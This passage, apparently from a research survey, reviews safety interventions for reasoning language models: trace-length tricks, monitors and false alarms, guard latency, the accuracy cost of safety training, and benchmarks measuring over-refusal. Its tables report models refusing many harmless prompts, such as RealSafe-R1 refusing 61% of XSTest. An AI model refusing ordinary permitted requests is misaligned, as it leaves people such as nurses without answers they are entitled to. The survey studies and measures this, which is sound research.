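A cruder approach avoids harmful reasoning by having the model reason less. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to change the length of the trace without any training. ZeroThink starts the reply with an empty thinking block, so the model goes straight to its answer. LessThink fills the block with one sentence saying that the model can answer without much thought. MoreThink lengthens the trace by removing the end-of-thinking token each time the model generates it, and may add "Wait" in its place, up to ten times or until the trace reaches 10,000 tokens.

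The table shows the share of safe replies from three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, first on StrongREJECT and then on WildJailbreak:

| Model size | Normal thinking | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 19.2% / 48.8% | 95.2% / 92.8% | 71.2% / 68.4% | 31.0% / 61.2% |
| 7 billion | 36.4% / 49.6% | 99.7% / 89.2% | 94.2% / 64.0% | 42.2% / 52.0% |
| 70 billion | 55.3% / 67.2% | 99.7% / 98.8% | 99.7% / 94.8% | 86.9% / 73.6% |

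ZeroThink looks almost ideal here, partly because an empty trace can't contain anything harmful. MoreThink also helped, but it can add thousands of tokens to every request.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that skipping the trace gives up the benefits of reasoning. Ghosal and colleagues measured that loss when they compared SafeThink with other defences on models that reason about images. Accuracy on MathVista fell from 63.51% to 54.41% with ZeroThink and to 52.98% with LessThink, while SafeThink left it almost unchanged. The loss was larger in some models. For example, LessThink reduced Vision-R1's accuracy by 17.6%.

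ZeroThink and LessThink also improved safety little in that comparison, where about 31% of attacks still succeeded. The attacks often used images, and each was allowed three tries, so they were harder to resist than the plain requests in StrongREJECT. Without its trace, a model relies on whatever safe behavior it has left, and these image models may have had less.

### Expected loss on harmless requests

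When an intervention changes only flagged requests, its average cost on harmless requests is

L = f · d

where f is the false-alarm rate per request and d is the average quality lost each time the software intervenes. A fixed refusal loses the whole answer, so d is 100%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, L is 1%. A monitor with ten times as many false alarms does less damage if its replacement costs only 5% of an answer's quality, since L is then 0.5%.

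ZeroThink has no monitor, so it is applied to every question (f is 100%) and the average MathVista score drops by the full 9 points or so. If a monitor triggered it on only 5% of harmless maths questions, chosen at random, the average loss would be less than half a point.

Halving either the false-alarm rate f or the damage per false alarm d halves the quality loss L, but cutting f or d by the same number of percentage points can have very different effects. If f is 10% and d is 60%, L is 6%. Cutting f by 5 points reduces L by 3 points, whereas cutting d by 5 points reduces it by only half a point. Better detection therefore helps most when the intervention is destructive, while better replacement helps most when false alarms are common and hard to reduce.

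In Hu and colleagues' work on CARE, both detection and the choice of replacement improved answer quality. Limiting contrastive decoding to flagged text raised quality from almost zero to 49.6, and changing the replacement to self-criticism added only about 6 points more. Detection mattered far more in this case because contrastive decoding without it ruined almost all responses, including those that needed no intervention, whose quality fell from 64.5 to nearly 0.

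Args decoding, a gentler method that uses the guard's scores to steer the choice of words, gave a different result. Answer quality was 53.1 even when it acted on every response, and restricting it to flagged text raised quality by only 3.1 points, to 56.2.

If undisturbed output would score a perfect 5, SFCoT's ratings suggest that truncation lowers the score by 2.9 points and rewriting by 0.4. A monitor that rewrites could then raise about seven times as many false alarms on harmless requests as one that truncates and do the same average damage. A better replacement doesn't help when the monitor misses a harmful trace, but a better monitor can reduce both misses and false alarms.

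The false-alarm rate also depends on who uses the service. Suppose that a monitor wrongly flags 30% of sensitive but harmless requests and 0.1% of the rest:

| Service | Share of harmless requests that are sensitive | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor | 0% | 0.1% |
| General assistant | 1% | 0.4% |
| Assistant for nurses | 20% | 6.1% |

The same software would look harmless in a maths test but be a nuisance in a hospital. The average loss in answer quality also doesn't show how the loss is spread across users, a few of whom may lose nearly every answer they need.

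### Harmless requests that look harmful

Several test sets measure over-refusal directly. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words or ambiguous wording, such as one asking how to "kill a process" (stop a computer program). *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that XSTest pairs these with unsafe prompts to check that a model responds to the intent and not to a keyword. OKTest has 300 similar prompts.

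*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds a set of 580 prompts, including some unsafe ones for comparison, and a set of multi-turn conversations. It also counts partial refusals separately from full ones. The separate count is useful for testing interventions in the trace, because a redirecting phrase may leave the nurse with half an answer, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

Ri and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether such interventions cause over-refusal, applying several published methods to four open models with 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. The methods that act during generation either had little effect or reduced attack success while increasing over-refusal. The safety training methods they tested reduced attack success and increased over-refusal even more. This fits their earlier finding that the outcome is usually settled early in the trace, since a phrase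 that makes refusal more likely may do so for harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

Their result is a reason for caution about these methods, but it doesn't prove that every intervention must work this way. For example, FreoStream's second check removed most wrong refusals with almost no increase in successful attacks.

Safety training can make over-refusal much worse. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation of DeepSeek-R1. The original model refused 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. After training with SafePath, which teaches a model to open its trace with a short safety phrase, it refused 41.2%. After STAR-1, which trains on about 1,000 examples of safety reasoning, it refused 36.4%. Both trained versions refused every harmful request that was stated directly, but refused less reliably when they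 had to piece the request together from fragments of a long text.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of training on three test sets of harmless prompts. The last column is the average share of safe replies on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT.

| Training | Refused, XSTest | Refused, OKTest | Refused, FalseReject | Safe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 3% | 3% | 8% | 51.68% |
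| SafeChain | 0% | 0% | 6% | 59.32% |
| STAR-1 | 30% | 24% | 51% | 94.26% |
| R1-Act | 39% | 35% | 73% | 78.78% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61% | 44% | 89% | 97.05% |
| SAVeR², no harmless training prompts | 42% | 36% | 65% | 98.99% |
| SAVeR², with harmless training prompts | 10% | 18% | 39% | 96.05% |

R1-Act refuses more harmless prompts than STAR-1 and is also less safe, so over-refusal is not simply a consequence of greater safety. Adding harmless prompts to SAVeR²'s training more than halved its average over-refusal but lowered its safety by about three points.

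The measured refusal rate also depends on the test. SAVeR² refuses 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but 39% of those in FalseReject, even though its harmless training prompts came from FalseReject's own collection. A method tested only on XSTest may therefore refuse harmless requests much more often than its score suggests. These percentages are closer to the 30% in the nurse example than to a refusal rate for ordinary traffic, so an operator still has to estimate how common harmless requests that look harmful are.

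### The time a harmless user waits

Unlike the other drawbacks, delay can affect every request, including those the monitor never flags. At 50 tokens a second, CARE's 40-token buffer delays the start of each response by 0.8 seconds. With a 1% false-alarm rate and one regeneration per alarm, regeneration adds only 0.008 seconds on average, so nearly all the delay comes from the buffer.

Guard models also add delay. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a guard that gives its verdict without reasoning took 0.067 seconds per prompt on one H100 processor. The paper also cites earlier work in which a guard took 34.9% longer when it wrote a single sentence of reasoning first, and 170.7% longer when it could reason freely. If a model had to pause for a check after each of 50 steps, the first guard would add about 3.4 seconds to a trace, or about 9 seconds if it could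 reason freely. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different hardware. An operator can hide most of the delay by letting the model continue during each check, as FreoStream does, but this increases exposure to harmful content.

Ghosal and colleagues measured much smaller delays for SafeThink. Averaged over five models, a reply took 7.6 seconds without a defence, 7.9 with SafeThink, 5.2 with LessThink and 4.6 with ZeroThink. These times come from 100 attack prompts, where a successful intervention often ends in a short refusal, and the time this saves can offset the time spent on checking. Harmless requests get no such saving, because the model still writes its full answer and the guard reads every step. *SFCoT* reports no times, although its method generates and scores several paraphrases of each grey-zone step.

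### The safety tax

Training the model to reason safely avoids the delay, but it can reduce accuracy on every request, not only those that trigger a false alarm. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this effect after finding large accuracy losses in models that had already learned to reason. They trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies, using two versions of the data. In the first, DirectRefusal, every trace was the sentence "I should not answer this question!" The second used long traces from the SafeChain dataset.

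| Model | Average accuracy, maths and science | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 40.76% | 16.70% |
| After learning to reason | 63.40% | 60.40% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.80% |
| Then trained on SafeChain data | 56.31% | 30.80% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but less accurate than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain data lowered its accuracy by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. Two other 32-billion-parameter models also lost accuracy on science questions, though one lost only one point with SafeChain data.

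Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Later work suggests that it depends heavily on the method. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same DirectRefusal data but limited how the training could change the model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a small correction:

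W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. With r = 1, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training this way made the answers of three distilled models about as safe as full training did and kept accuracy close to the original, with slight drops on some tests. So the short refusals don't have to damage reasoning. The proposed explanation is that refusal needs only a simple change to the weights, while full training changes many things that reasoning depends on. The tests covered safety and reasoning, but not over-refusal or attacks designed to get round refusals.

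Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, kept full training but changed the examples and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Their best instructions for the model that wrote the safe example traces were to refuse harmful requests without considering other ways to fulfil them. On the 32-billion-parameter distillation, average attack success fell from 52.0% to 3.3%, while accuracy fell only from 73.5% to 73.4%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation still lost about 5 points of accuracy.

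Two of their other results help to explain the original losses. Training on empty traces followed by a fixed refusal reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's score on one maths test from 92.2% to 52.2%, although the two smallest models' scores fell much less. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best, and reasoning declined sharply at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the rate that Huang and colleagues had used. Part of the loss therefore probably came from too high a learning rate.

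Here too, harmless examples reduced over-refusal. For the same model, over-refusal on XSTest reached 54.7% without them and was 12.0% or lower with 100 of them. Those 100 examples came from XSTest itself, and the model was tested on the other 150, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar requests.

SAVeR² tackles the loss of accuracy inside the training step. At each step it computes one gradient for safety, gₛ, and one for reasoning, gᵣ. If the two conflict, so that their inner product ⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩ is negative, it replaces the safety gradient with

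gₛ′ = gₛ − (⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩ / ‖gᵣ‖²) · gᵣ

For example, if gₛ is (1, −1) and gᵣ is (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (1, 0). The correction removes the part of the safety update that would have harmed reasoning and keeps the rest. The guarantee holds only for small steps, because the formula ignores the curvature of the loss. In practice, average accuracy on maths, code and general knowledge rose slightly in the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models and fell from 65.50% to 64.82% in the 7-billion-parameter model. On the full DeepSeek-R1, the MMLU score fell from 86.63% to 85.29%.

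Safety training with these methods often lowers accuracy by a point or two, far less than the 31 points that Huang and colleagues found with DirectRefusal. Over-refusal has been harder to reduce, as SAVeR²'s 39% on FalseReject shows. Methods that leave the weights unchanged can lower accuracy as much as training does. SFCoT, which involves no training, lost 7 points on grade-school maths, about as much as s1.1-32B lost from training on SafeChain data.
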